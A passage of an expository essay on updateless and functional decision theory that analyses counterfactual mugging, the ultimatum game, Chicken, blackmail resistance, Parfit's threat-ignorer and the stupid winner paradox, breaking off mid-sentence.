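# How updateless agents and their commitments can be exploited by other agents

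## What is an updateless agent, and what counts as exploiting one?

An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Most accounts of rational choice instead describe an updateful agent, which revises its beliefs after observing something and picks the action that looks best by the revised beliefs. The updateless alternative took shape around 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum, among people who wanted a theory of choice for agents whose behaviour others can predict. Such predictions can shape the situation an agent faces. For example, kidnappers may never target someone known for refusing to pay ransoms.

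An updateless agent acts as if it had made many promises in advance, and its defenders hold that this protects it in dealings with others. But a rival who can foresee what the agent will do in every circumstance may be able to harm it by choosing which circumstance it faces. Assessing how much damage a rival can do this way requires some terms from both decision theory and game theory.

### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

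The main decision theories agree that an agent should maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about how to account for the agent's own choice when assigning those probabilities. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what an action causes, while evidential decision theory (EDT) also counts what the action is evidence of. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) summarises CDT as choosing the action with the best causal effect and EDT as choosing the one with the best news value, meaning the action the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken.

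Causal and evidential agents choose differently in Newcomb's problem. The agent can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. A causal agent takes both boxes, because nothing it does now can change what is in the closed one. An evidential agent takes only the closed box, because agents who do so nearly always find the $1,000,000.

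Despite their differences, CDT and EDT both have the agent update its beliefs on what it has seen before it weighs its actions. Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009 according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, challenges this step. A trustworthy predictor, who is good at forecasting the agent's choices, tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing back. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the money.

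By its revised beliefs the agent has nothing to gain. Paying costs $100, refusing costs nothing, and the $1,000 belongs to a world that did not come about. Causal and evidential agents both refuse. Before the toss, however, the sums look different:

- a rule of paying on heads is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450;
- a rule of refusing on heads is worth $0.

Either kind of agent would sign a binding contract to pay if offered one in advance. Without the contract, each refuses when asked to pay, which goes against what it would have wanted beforehand. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen. If it is right with probability *p* about both payers and refusers, paying is worth 500*p* − 50 dollars on average and refusing is worth 500(1 − *p*) dollars, so paying is better when *p* is above 55%.

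A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. An updateless agent ranks policies by its prior, the beliefs it held before making any observations. It then takes the action that the best policy gives for what it has actually observed, which in counterfactual mugging means paying.

An updateless agent can still respond to what it observes, because a policy can prescribe different actions for different observations, and usually the best one does. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives an example. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and someone draws them out one at a time. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability of red, and it scores better the more accurate it is. The policy with the highest expected score is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn, which is one half at the start and four ninths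 if the first ball was red. An updateful agent would give the same answers. The two kinds of agent act differently only when what the agent would do on one observation affects what happens to it in other situations, as it does when somebody is predicting it.

### The versions of updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) originated in Dai's 2009 post, though the name came later. Dai describes the agent as a program, S, that receives an input X containing all its memories and perceptions and must return an output. The world is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. S calculates what would follow from each possible output on input X, across all the world programs it has preferences about, and returns the output with the best expected result. S never discards the worlds that conflict with X.

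Dai's version of counterfactual mugging shows the mechanism. The agent starts with $100, and the prize is $10,000. In the heads branch the world program runs S, and in the tails branch it runs a predictor of S, so S's output determines the result in both. Paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, distinguishes three versions of UDT. On seeing an observation, UDT 1.0 takes the action that maximises the expected utility of "my code outputs this action on seeing this observation", calculated from its prior. Choosing one action at a time in this way turned out to be a flaw. Dai later restated the problem in a message now available in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In Dai's version, someone copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers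 1 and 2. Each copy must pick option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick differently and nothing if they pick alike. Copy 1, running UDT 1.0, must work out what its algorithm should return on input 1. The answer depends on what the algorithm returns on input 2, which the calculation doesn't determine.

UDT 1.1 avoids the difficulty by picking the whole policy first. There are four policies in the copying problem. "A on both numbers" and "B on both numbers" earn nothing, while "A on 1, B on 2" and its mirror image earn $10 per copy. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie the same way, so they end up with the same policy, and each plays its own part in it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule formally. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

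EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*),

summing over the ways *E* in which the world programs might run. M(*f*, *E*) is the probability the agent gives to *E* if it implements *f*, and U(*E*) is how much it values *E*. The agent finds the mapping *f*\* with the highest total and, on receiving input X, returns *f*\*(X). The input plays no part in the search for *f*\*.

UDT 2, which Dai proposed in January 2011, makes two more changes. The agent chooses among programs it could become, rather than among tables of inputs and outputs as in UDT 1.1, and it also chooses how long to think before choosing a program. The second change takes into account the disadvantages of deliberating, including what a rival may do in the meantime. Dai was not very happy with the result. Part of the problem, as Demski explains, is that thinking longer means learning things by calculation, which is a kind of updating.

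Functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent that treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. The paper compares this to two working calculators doing the same sum. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same. A good prediction of the agent is like the second calculator, so when an FDT agent imagines acting differently, it also imagines the prediction changing. The paper's formula picks single actions, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that picks policies.

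MacDermott and colleagues divide FDT into updatelessness and a wider notion of consequence, on which an agent's choice has logical effects on everything that runs or models the same procedure. They show that the two components have separate effects, since an updateless agent with ordinary causal reasoning still defects against an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma because it takes the copy's behaviour as given. It is less clear how FDT differs from UDT. Dai meant UDT to evaluate actions in a more evidential way, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that neither theory has a full formal definition, and they judge that both are meant to capture the same notion of dependence.

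That lack of a definition is a weakness. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that gives the agent beliefs about what would follow from its outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct map of logical dependencies, and they call finding such a map from evidence perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The missing definition matters little in a small game with a stated payoff for every outcome, but it matters much more when two agents have to reason about each other.

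### Commitments that nobody announces

Yudkowsky and Soares describe their agents as acting the way they would ideally have committed themselves to act. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes this whole family of theories as something like cooperation with one's past self. Both descriptions fit, as long as one remembers that a single policy contains many commitments. Suppose someone may offer a person any whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. A policy for that person is a list of eleven answers, ten of which will never be used. An updateless agent is committed to all eleven, and to its answers for every other situation its prior allows for, including many it never considered individually.

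Such commitments can be worth a great deal. MacDermott and colleagues calculate the payoffs in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees the large box is full. Causal and evidential agents who see a full box take everything. The predictor foresees this, so they seldom see a full box, and they average $11,000. An agent that would leave the $1,000 behind averages $990,010.

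An updateful agent that sees such a problem coming will want to bind itself, as a way to match an updateless agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows why this falls short for a causal agent, which will bind itself only with respect to predictions it can still affect. Anyone who copied its program last week can still use that copy to predict it, and the agent sees no point in changing its behavior for the sake of a prediction it can't affect. An updateless agent doesn't make this distinction between predictions, and acts as though the commitment had always been in force.

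Commitments of this sort, called logical commitments here, hold because others can work out from the agent's decision procedure what it will do. They require no promise or public act, and they influence only those who can work this out. Because an unannounced commitment has no date, people in this debate speak of logical time, the order in which decisions depend on one another through reasoning. Suppose Ann will decide at noon whether to take a job, and at eleven Bob decides whether to apply for it, having worked out from what he knows of Ann exactly what she will do. Although Bob decides first by the clock, Ann decides first in logical time, because his choice depends on hers and hers does not depend on his.

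Demski observes that, in this sense, an updateless agent decides before any updateful agent that understands it. The updateful agent takes the updateless agent's policy as given and chooses its best response. Demski adds that an updateless agent really wants the option of moving first, since it loses nothing by deciding early if it can decide to wait.

### Two games

The ultimatum game is the simplest setting in which the order in which players commit determines who gets what. A proposer offers a responder some part of $10, in whole dollars. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing.

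An updateful responder who is offered $1 compares $1 with $0 and accepts. A proposer who foresees this offers $1 and keeps $9. If the responder instead has a policy of refusing anything below $5, and the proposer knows it, then offering $1 earns the proposer nothing, and the proposer does best to offer $5 and keep $5. A responder whose policy was to refuse anything below $9 would get $9 from the same proposer. In each case the proposer acts first, but the responder's policy determines the split because it comes earlier in logical time. The proposer can also have this advantage. If the proposer will offer $1 whatever the responder's policy is, and the responder knows it, then the responder's best policy is to accept $1.

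The other game is Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver whose choices label the rows.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **Go straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

The best choice depends on what the other driver does. Against a driver who will swerve, going straight earns 5 and swerving earns 0. Against a driver who will go straight, swerving loses 1 and going straight loses 100. If a driver thinks the other will go straight with probability *q*, going straight is worth 5 − 105*q* and swerving is worth −*q*. Going straight is better only when *q* is below 5/104, or about 4.8%, so a driver needs to be more than 95% sure that the other will swerve. If both drivers go straight with probability 5/104, neither can do better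 by changing, and each averages about −0.05.

This changes when one driver can commit first and the other can see it. Suppose she locks her steering wheel straight ahead in full view of him. He must now choose between −1 and −100, so he swerves and she gets 5, with no risk to her as long as he responds to incentives. If she had visibly committed to swerving, he would have gone straight and left her with −1. Economists call this the leader's advantage, or the Stackelberg advantage after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets in which one firm fixes its output before its rival does. Thomas Schelling made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a negotiation can gain by giving up its freedom to back down, as long as the other side learns of this in time and can still give way.

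An updateless agent gets the leader's advantage without locking anything in. Demski notes that in games like Chicken it can be a bully or have a policy of never giving way to bullies, and updateful opponents who know its policy have to adapt. This works only if the opponent knows the policy and is the sort that adapts. If the opponent is another updateless agent with the same policy, both go straight and each loses 100, which is the danger in what the literature calls commitment races.

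### What exploitation is

A counterpart exploits an agent when it gains, at the agent's expense, by anticipating how the agent's policy responds. A workable benchmark for both the gain and the expense is how the same encounter would have gone if the counterpart had known nothing about how this agent or others built like it respond, and had relied on its beliefs about agents in general. If the benchmark left in knowledge of similar agents, a population of identical pushovers would count as safe, because a counterpart that knew nothing about one of them would still treat it badly based on what it knew about the others.

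In another version of the ultimatum, the responder accepts any offer above zero. A proposer who knows nothing about this responder may think that half of all responders refuse less than $5 and the rest accept anything. By that estimate, offering $1 earns the proposer $4.50 on average ($9 half the time) and offering $5 earns a certain $5, so the proposer offers $5. Once the proposer learns this responder's policy, it offers $1 and keeps $9. Anticipating the policy gains the proposer $4 at the responder's expense.

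Chicken works the same way. A driver who sees a 10% chance that the other agent will go straight will swerve, since the expected payoff is −5.5 for going straight and −0.1 for swerving. If the other agent always swerves, both get 0. Once the driver learns that the other agent always swerves, the driver goes straight and gets 5, while the other agent gets −1. By this standard, the updateless bully exploits its updateful opponents, which is a large part of the case for being updateless.

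Counterfactual mugging shows that a test for exploitation must also specify when to start counting gains and losses. If the coin lands heads, the agent loses $100 to the predictor. Counted from before the toss, however, the agent gains $450 on average at the predictor's expense, so it hasn't been exploited. It would be exploited if the predictor were a cheat with a two-headed coin. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability *h* to an honest predictor and 1 − *h* to a cheat, and the agent can't observe anything that distinguishes them. Paying is then worth 450*h* − 100(1 − *h*) dollars on average, which is positive whenever *h* is above 2/11, or about 18%. An agent with such a prior pays, and if all the predictors it meets are cheats, it loses $100 every time, even though paying is a good policy by its own prior. A test for exploitation therefore has to calculate average gains and losses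 from the true odds rather than the agent's prior.

An agent can also do badly without anyone exploiting it. If a proposer misjudges the game and gives away $8 of the $10, the responder can take the $8 without having foreseen anything. And an agent can be harmed without anyone profiting. If a driver who always goes straight meets another who has fallen asleep at the wheel, and so anticipates nothing, both lose 100.

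The difference between harm and exploitation matters most for threats. An agent that never yields cannot be exploited with threats, because a threatener gains nothing by predicting its behavior, but it can still be harmed. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who goes ahead only when she expects payment, but who has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly expecting it from someone who would refuse. Carrying out the threat costs each side $1,000,000, so the refuser loses $900 on average, slightly less than the $1,000 that paying would cost, and the blackmailer loses just as much.

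## Why are updateless agents said to resist blackmail, and when does that fail?

Defenders of updateless choice give blackmail as one of their main examples of how it protects an agent. A blackmailer who can predict her targets has no reason to threaten someone who will refuse, so a policy of refusing should keep most threats away. This argument works well against such blackmailers, but it can fail if even a few threats come from people who would make them whether or not the target will refuse. How many such threats it takes depends on the size of the demand compared with the threatened harm.

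### Blackmailers who predict their targets

In counterfactual blackmail, an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an artificial agent has grown rich by trading shares. A researcher gets its source code and can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, during which the agent can stop it by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

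An updateful agent that finds the virus released pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus and collects the money. An updateless agent compares policies instead. It would lose $100 million under a policy of paying, because the researcher would release the virus, and nothing under a policy of refusing, because he would hold it back. So it refuses, even if it sees that the virus is out. Soares and Fallenstein explain that, in a sense, it acts as if it couldn't tell a real release from the researcher's prediction of how it would react to one.

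A causal agent will bind itself only against predictions it can still affect, so it is vulnerable to a variant called retro blackmail. The researcher copies the agent's original code, and the agent then gets a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides what to do. If the agent is sure that the copy would turn the modification down, it expects the researcher to release the virus regardless of what the agent does now. Binding itself to refuse would then raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to avoid the modification. An updateless agent that treats the copy's decision and its own as a single decision concludes that if it would accept the modification, the copy would too, and the researcher would never release the virus.

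Yudkowsky and Soares describe a problem called mechanical blackmail, in which the demand is much smaller relative to the harm. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, and she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay.

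An updateful agent that receives her letter would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so it pays, and she knows it is a safe target. An FDT agent considers what would follow from each answer its decision procedure might give to such a letter. If the answer is "pay", she starts the program and the agent loses $1,000, but if it is "refuse", she never starts the program. The agent therefore refuses, and if she is a perfect predictor, she never sends it the letter.

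Refusing is still the better policy if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, because it costs slightly less on average than paying the $1,000 she demands. The two policies break even at 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the FDT agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, since refusing costs an average of only $110 at 0.011% and $1,100 at 0.11%.

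### Parfit's threat-ignorer

The argument is older than updateless decision theory. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a version of it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he imagines people who cannot deceive one another and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. He distinguishes threats from warnings. Someone who says she will do X unless you do Y is making a threat if X would be worse for both of you, and a warning if X would be worse only for you.

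An ordinary threat doesn't work when everyone knows that the threatener would back down. A person can therefore gain a great deal by becoming what Parfit calls a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, and letting everyone know it. He could demand the largest share of whatever a group earns together, or even enslave people by threatening to destroy them along with himself.

In a case called "My Slavery", two people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out any threat he has made but doesn't make threats he expects to leave him worse off. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he uses it to force the other to work for him. He has to leave the slave a life worth living, since otherwise the slave would have no reason to give in. Killing the master would not help, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret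 number. The slave can free himself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats even when this will be worse for him. A threat against a known threat-ignorer would end with both of them dead, so the master stops making threats.

Parfit concludes that in such a world it would probably be best for each person to become a threat-ignorer who also keeps promises. His threat-ignorer has to change himself to gain this protection, while an updateless agent has it from the start, but both are protected only if the threatener looks ahead. Parfit points out that the master foolishly failed to threaten that he would disregard any such change in the slave. If the master had made that threat, he would have kept threatening a slave who ignored his threats, and the change would have killed them both.

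### What the argument takes for granted

Refusing protects the agent in these cases because of four assumptions:

- the threatener accurately predicts how this particular target will respond;
- she acts on the prediction, and makes no threat when she expects a refusal;
- carrying out a refused threat costs her enough to put her off;
- the agent's prior is right about all of this.

A policy of refusing blackmail doesn't protect an agent if few others refuse and the blackmailer can't tell who will. Suppose that the blackmailer in mechanical blackmail has 10,000 possible targets and knows that nine would refuse, but not which nine. If she threatens everyone, she collects $9,991,000 from the payers and loses $9,000,000 on the refusers, so she goes ahead. Each refuser loses $1,000,000, while each payer loses $1,000. If there were ten refusers, she would collect $9,990,000 and lose $10,000,000,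 so she would threaten no one.

The more a refused threat costs the threatener, the more accurate her predictions have to be. If a refused threat costs her *c* and a successful one earns her *x*, she profits on average whenever the chance of payment is above *c*/(*c* + *x*). If *c* is $1,000,000 and *x* is $1,000, she needs to be about 99.9% sure of being paid. If publishing the information cost her only $1, a chance of 0.1% would be enough, and she would threaten many people she thinks will probably refuse. If she would be glad to publish it anyway, she is giving what Parfit calls a warning, and refusing does nothing to discourage it.

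### How many undeterrable threats is it worth refusing?

A threat is deterrable if the threatener makes it only when she expects the target to give in. An undeterrable threat comes regardless of the target's policy. It may come from a fanatic, someone who enjoys doing harm, or a blackmailer who misjudges the target. An agent with a policy of refusing avoids deterrable threats but suffers the full harm of undeterrable ones.

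Suppose that an agent faces at most one threat. If its policy is to pay, it receives a deterrable threat with probability *a*. It receives an undeterrable threat with probability *b* under either policy. Each threat demands *x* and will do harm *L* if refused, where *L* is larger than *x*. On average:

- paying costs (*a* + *b*)*x*;
- refusing costs *bL*.

Refusing is better when *bL* is less than (*a* + *b*)*x*, which is the same as

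*b*/(*a* + *b*) < *x*/*L*.

The left side is the share of a payer's threats that would have come even if it refused to pay, and the right side is the demand as a fraction of the harm. In mechanical blackmail with a fallible predictor, a payer always gets a letter, so *a* + *b* is 1. A refuser gets one by mistake with probability 0.0009, so *b* is 0.0009. The left side is therefore 0.09%, just under the right side, which is 0.1%.

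| | Demand | Harm | Refusing is better if the undeterrable share is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 66.7% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| A $1 demand | $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

An agent should refuse even if many of the threats are undeterrable when the demand is nearly as large as the harm, but when the demand is much smaller than the harm, it should refuse only if it is almost certain that refusing would have deterred the threat. Suppose the demand is $1,000, the harm is $1,000,000, and an agent that pays has a 10% chance of facing a deterrable threat and a 0.02% chance of facing an undeterrable one. Refusing would prevent 500 out of every 501 threats, but it would still cost $200 on average, while paying would cost $100.20.

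A blackmailer can take advantage of this by asking for less. If an agent's prior is that 1% of blackmailers can't be deterred, its best policy is to pay any demand below $10,000 to avoid a harm of $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows this will ask for slightly less than $10,000.

An error in an updateless agent's prior can lose it money whether it underestimates or overestimates the share of threats that are undeterrable. Suppose an agent that pays has a 10% chance of receiving a threat, with the same demand and harm as in mechanical blackmail. One agent believes almost none of these threats are undeterrable, but 1% are. It refuses and loses $1,000 on average, when paying would have cost $100. Another agent believes 1% are undeterrable, but only 0.01% are. It pays and loses $100 on average, when refusing would have cost $10. Nobody profits from the first agent's mistake, but most of what the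 second agent loses goes to blackmailers who would not have threatened an agent that refuses.

### Threats that look undeterrable

An agent can respond differently to each kind of threat it can tell apart, and the condition applies to each kind separately. If it could always recognise undeterrable threats, its best policy would be to pay those and refuse all others. In the example where refusing everything costs $200 and paying everything costs $100.20, this policy would cost 20 cents.

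Such a policy gives every other blackmailer a reason to imitate the threats that the agent pays. Suppose the undeterrable threats come from fanatics who sign their letters with a particular symbol. An ordinary blackmailer who has worked out the agent's policy will copy the symbol. The agent could refuse all letters that carry it, but then it suffers the full harm whenever a letter is genuine. By the condition above, refusing is better only when *a* is more than *b*(*L*/*x* − 1). With a demand of $1,000 and a harm of $1,000,000, that means more than 999 imitations for every genuine letter. Below that number, the agent does best to pay them all, even if its prior is exactly right about how many are fakes.

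Blackmailers who imitate undeterrable fanatics can exploit an updateless agent without being dangerous or willing to carry out their threats. They only need to produce the observation that triggers payment under the agent's policy, as long as a few real fanatics exist to make that policy worthwhile. The agent can make imitation less profitable by giving in only some of the time, but that won't stop a rival who really is undeterrable.

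### Should someone already facing ruin pay a dollar?

The arithmetic so far compares policies from before any threat arrives. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to comparing them from that point. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and he finds its advice on blackmail insane. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even someone who would refuse can end up in this position. You are also certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. Refusers seldom get such letters, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant because you have already received one and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

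In an October 2022 comment on Schwarz's post, a defender of functional decision theory (FDT) replied that an FDT agent will pay if the demand is small enough given how often the blackmailer errs. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the agent refuses to pay $1 only when fewer than one in a million of the threats it would face as a payer would still be made if it were a refuser. An agent could hardly ever be that confident about a real threat, so an FDT agent with a sensible prior would nearly always pay the dollar. Schwarz accepted the point about small demands but answered that the blackmailer could be even more reliable. If she threatens only one refuser in ten million, refusing costs 10 cents on average, so the FDT agent refuses. His objection still holds, but it requires a more extreme case than his original wording suggests.

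The two sides also disagree about how to measure an agent's success. Suppose that ten million agents each meet this blackmailer. If they all have a policy of paying, they lose $10 million in total, but if they all have a policy of refusing, one of them loses $1 million and the rest lose nothing. Defenders take this as proof that refusing is the better way to choose. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he would rather compare how agents do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that test, an agent who already holds the letter does better by paying. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

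Yudkowsky and Soares tried to give a neutral test for comparing decision theories. They call a problem fair, roughly, if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They have no formal definition of fairness, but they know of no fair problem in which an agent using functional decision theory (FDT) does worse than agents using rival theories. Schwarz thinks the test isn't neutral, because it favours FDT only if "depends" is read in a way that seems tailored to the theory.

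He also proposes changing what an agent wants so that it resists blackmail. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. In mechanical blackmail, it will refuse if it values ruining the blackmailer at more than $999,000. Blackmailers who predict this will leave it alone, as they would an FDT agent. The commenter objected that this blurs the line between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them. Pride doesn't help with undeterrable threats either. If money is what counts, the limit on *b*/(*a* + *b*) applies to anyone with a policy of refusing, whatever their reason.

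### A useful disposition and a rational act

Parfit did not think his argument made it rational to ignore a threat. In the sequel to "My Slavery", the slave has become disposed to ignore threats and has won his freedom. His former master briefly forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it, because refusing was disastrous for the former slave and better for nobody.

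The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that the agent had good reason to acquire, and at first he accepted that the former slave should refuse. He later allowed people to abandon a disposition once they know that having it has not made their lives go better. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changes the story so that this exception does not apply. The disposition once saved the former slave's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. On Gauthier's revised view he should still refuse and die, merely because the disposition was useful in the past.

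Defenders of updateless choice can't let the agent give in whenever refusing would be disastrous. Once a threat-fulfiller with a bomb has made his threat, refusing is always disastrous, so this exception would amount to a policy of giving in. They can allow a narrower exception for threats that result from a genuine lapse of memory by the threatener. The master's threat did not depend on what the former slave would do, and since neither can deceive the other, the master could not fake a lapse to get more coconuts. An updateless agent could therefore hand over the coconut this once and still be protected against ordinary threats by its policy of refusing them. Parfit rules this out in a note by stipulating that a disposition with exceptions would not have been as good for the person who had it. If that is so, and lapses are rare enough, the updateless agent refuses and dies.

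Parfit calls such a refusal irrational because a person needs only the disposition to refuse in order to benefit, and the acts that come from it are unwelcome side effects. He illustrates this with a case named after Thomas Schelling, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it and realises that threats are now useless. Taking the drug is rational, but while drugged the man also burns his own manuscripts, which achieves nothing.

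An FDT agent would agree about the manuscripts, because the robber responds to the sight of the drug and would have behaved the same way if the manuscripts had not burned. In mechanical blackmail, however, the blackmailer responds to a prediction of whether the agent will refuse. If the agent's decision procedure led it to pay on receiving the letter, an accurate predictor would have foreseen this and sent the letter. So the agent is protected only if it would actually refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even after receiving the letter, an FDT agent wouldn't want to switch to causal decision theory for that one decision, because an agent that made such switches would be a tempting target.

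This reply is weakest where the blackmailer has made a mistake. An agent that has resolved to refuse and still receives a letter knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly, so its policy of refusing has already failed to prevent the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and say that the agent should refuse anyway, because it benefits from being the kind of agent that does. Parfit considers that a reason to become such an agent, but not a reason to refuse now. Both sides agree about which policy to have before any threat arrives and about what each act will lead to afterwards. They disagree about whether to judge the act by its own results or by the results of the policy it belongs to.

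The dispute over whether refusing blackmail is rational could affect what a blackmailer does, even though she cares only whether her target will refuse. Parfit allows that people may be unable to become threat-ignorers, or to convince others that they are, unless they believe that ignoring threats is rational. Someone whose beliefs are visible to others may therefore lose the protection of being a threat-ignorer if they come to accept his argument that ignoring threats is irrational.

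## How can a simple, predictable agent beat one that can predict it?

Blackmailers benefit from seeming fanatical, because a target that thinks it can't deter a threat will often give in. An agent can gain a similar advantage without threatening anyone, by being easy to predict. A player who knows what its opponent will do has good reason to adapt to it, and may end up with a much worse deal than the opponent gets.

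### The stupid winner

In the demand game, two players each secretly write down a sum of money. If the sums total $10 or less, each player gets what they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. Two superintelligent players could presumably settle on $5 each.

Now suppose that a human plays against a superintelligence that can predict his choice perfectly. The human writes $9. The superintelligence foresees this and knows that it will get $1 if it writes $1 and nothing if it writes more. It therefore writes $1, and the human gets $9. Early writers on updateless decision theory called this the stupid winner paradox.

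The human only has to know that the superintelligence will work out his demand and choose the best reply; he doesn't have to simulate it. The best reply to a demand of *d* dollars is 10 − *d*, so he gets whatever he asks for, up to $9. If he asked for $10, the superintelligence would have no reason to leave him anything. Without knowing how it would respond, he might have asked for $5, so anticipating its response gains him $4 at its expense. His demand comes earlier in logical time only because the superintelligence has the computing power to find out what he wrote.

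An updateless agent could avoid this if it couldn't calculate the human's demand but could read his slip of paper before writing its own. It could then hold out for $5 whatever he had written, like the responder in the ultimatum game who refuses anything less.

When the agent calculates the demand, however, its policy has no observation to respond to. The demand is one of the mathematical facts that the agent uses to compare policies, and the best policy against a fixed demand of $9 is to write $1. In Dai's formulation, an updateless agent sets aside what it has observed but uses everything it can calculate. The obvious remedy is to extend updatelessness to calculated facts, which is known as logical updatelessness, but this has its own difficulties.

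### Agent Simulates Predictor

A version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor has the same structure. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor, enough to run her calculation and learn her prediction. The predictor can't run the agent's calculation, but she can reason about it. She knows that the agent will learn her prediction before it chooses, treat the prediction as settled, and take both boxes for the extra $1,000, just as a causal agent would. So she leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only the $1,000. A person too slow to calculate her prediction would get $1,000,000 if she could see that they would take only the closed box.

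The predictor and the human who demands $9 both choose their moves by thinking about how the stronger player will respond. The predictor would fill the closed box for an agent that she expected to take one box, and the human would ask for $5 if he knew that his opponent would hold out for $5. Some early participants in the debate saw nothing puzzling here because, they said, the set-up turns the predictor into a rock, meaning something whose behaviour doesn't depend on anyone else's. They argued that an agent that gets a poor result from a rock has not made a mistake, and their argument would also apply to the human. But neither player is a rock in this sense, since a real rock would leave the closed box empty for every agent.

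An agent that reasons by searching for proofs has a further difficulty. It would take one box if it could prove that doing so implies a prediction of one box. But the predictor could only foresee a choice that the agent reached with a small part of its own computing power. While the agent is still searching, it can't know that it will stop that early, so it never finds the proof. The formal versions of the theory had no notion of deciding to stop thinking, and UDT 2 was partly Dai's attempt to add one.

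### When simulation destroys cooperation

In 2009 Dai described a case in which the ability to simulate an opponent hurts both players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In Dai's version, one player, the opener, moves first, and the other, the follower, sees that move before choosing. The players reason similarly but aren't exact copies, so before either moves, each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's.

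A follower that updates on the opener's move has nothing left to learn about that move, so it defects. An updateless follower doesn't update on the move, so it still expects that if its policy is to cooperate, the opener will cooperate too and both players will get $3.

If the follower is powerful enough to simulate the opener exactly, it can calculate the opener's move. Once the follower is certain of that move, its own choice can't be evidence about what the opener does. Defecting then earns it $5 instead of $3 against a cooperator, and $1 instead of nothing against a defector. So the follower defects, and the opener, expecting this, defects too. Each gets $1, which is $2 less than if the follower had been less powerful.

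One objection was that the opener could make its move depend on the follower's, so that a simulation would have no definite answer. Dai replied that the follower can keep simulating until the opener runs out of time and has to move. The follower also cannot choose whether to simulate. In Dai's theory, that depends on the "mathematical intuition", the component that works out what would follow from each choice, and the agent does not choose how that component works. A less accurate component might do better in this game, but it would do worse in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who can simulate the opponent exactly wins every round.

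### A proof-based agent plays Chicken

A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* wrote down an updateless agent simple enough to show exactly where the weakness lies. For each action *a*, the agent finds the highest payoff *u* for which it can prove the statement "if I take *a*, I get at least *u*". Call this number the guarantee of *a*:

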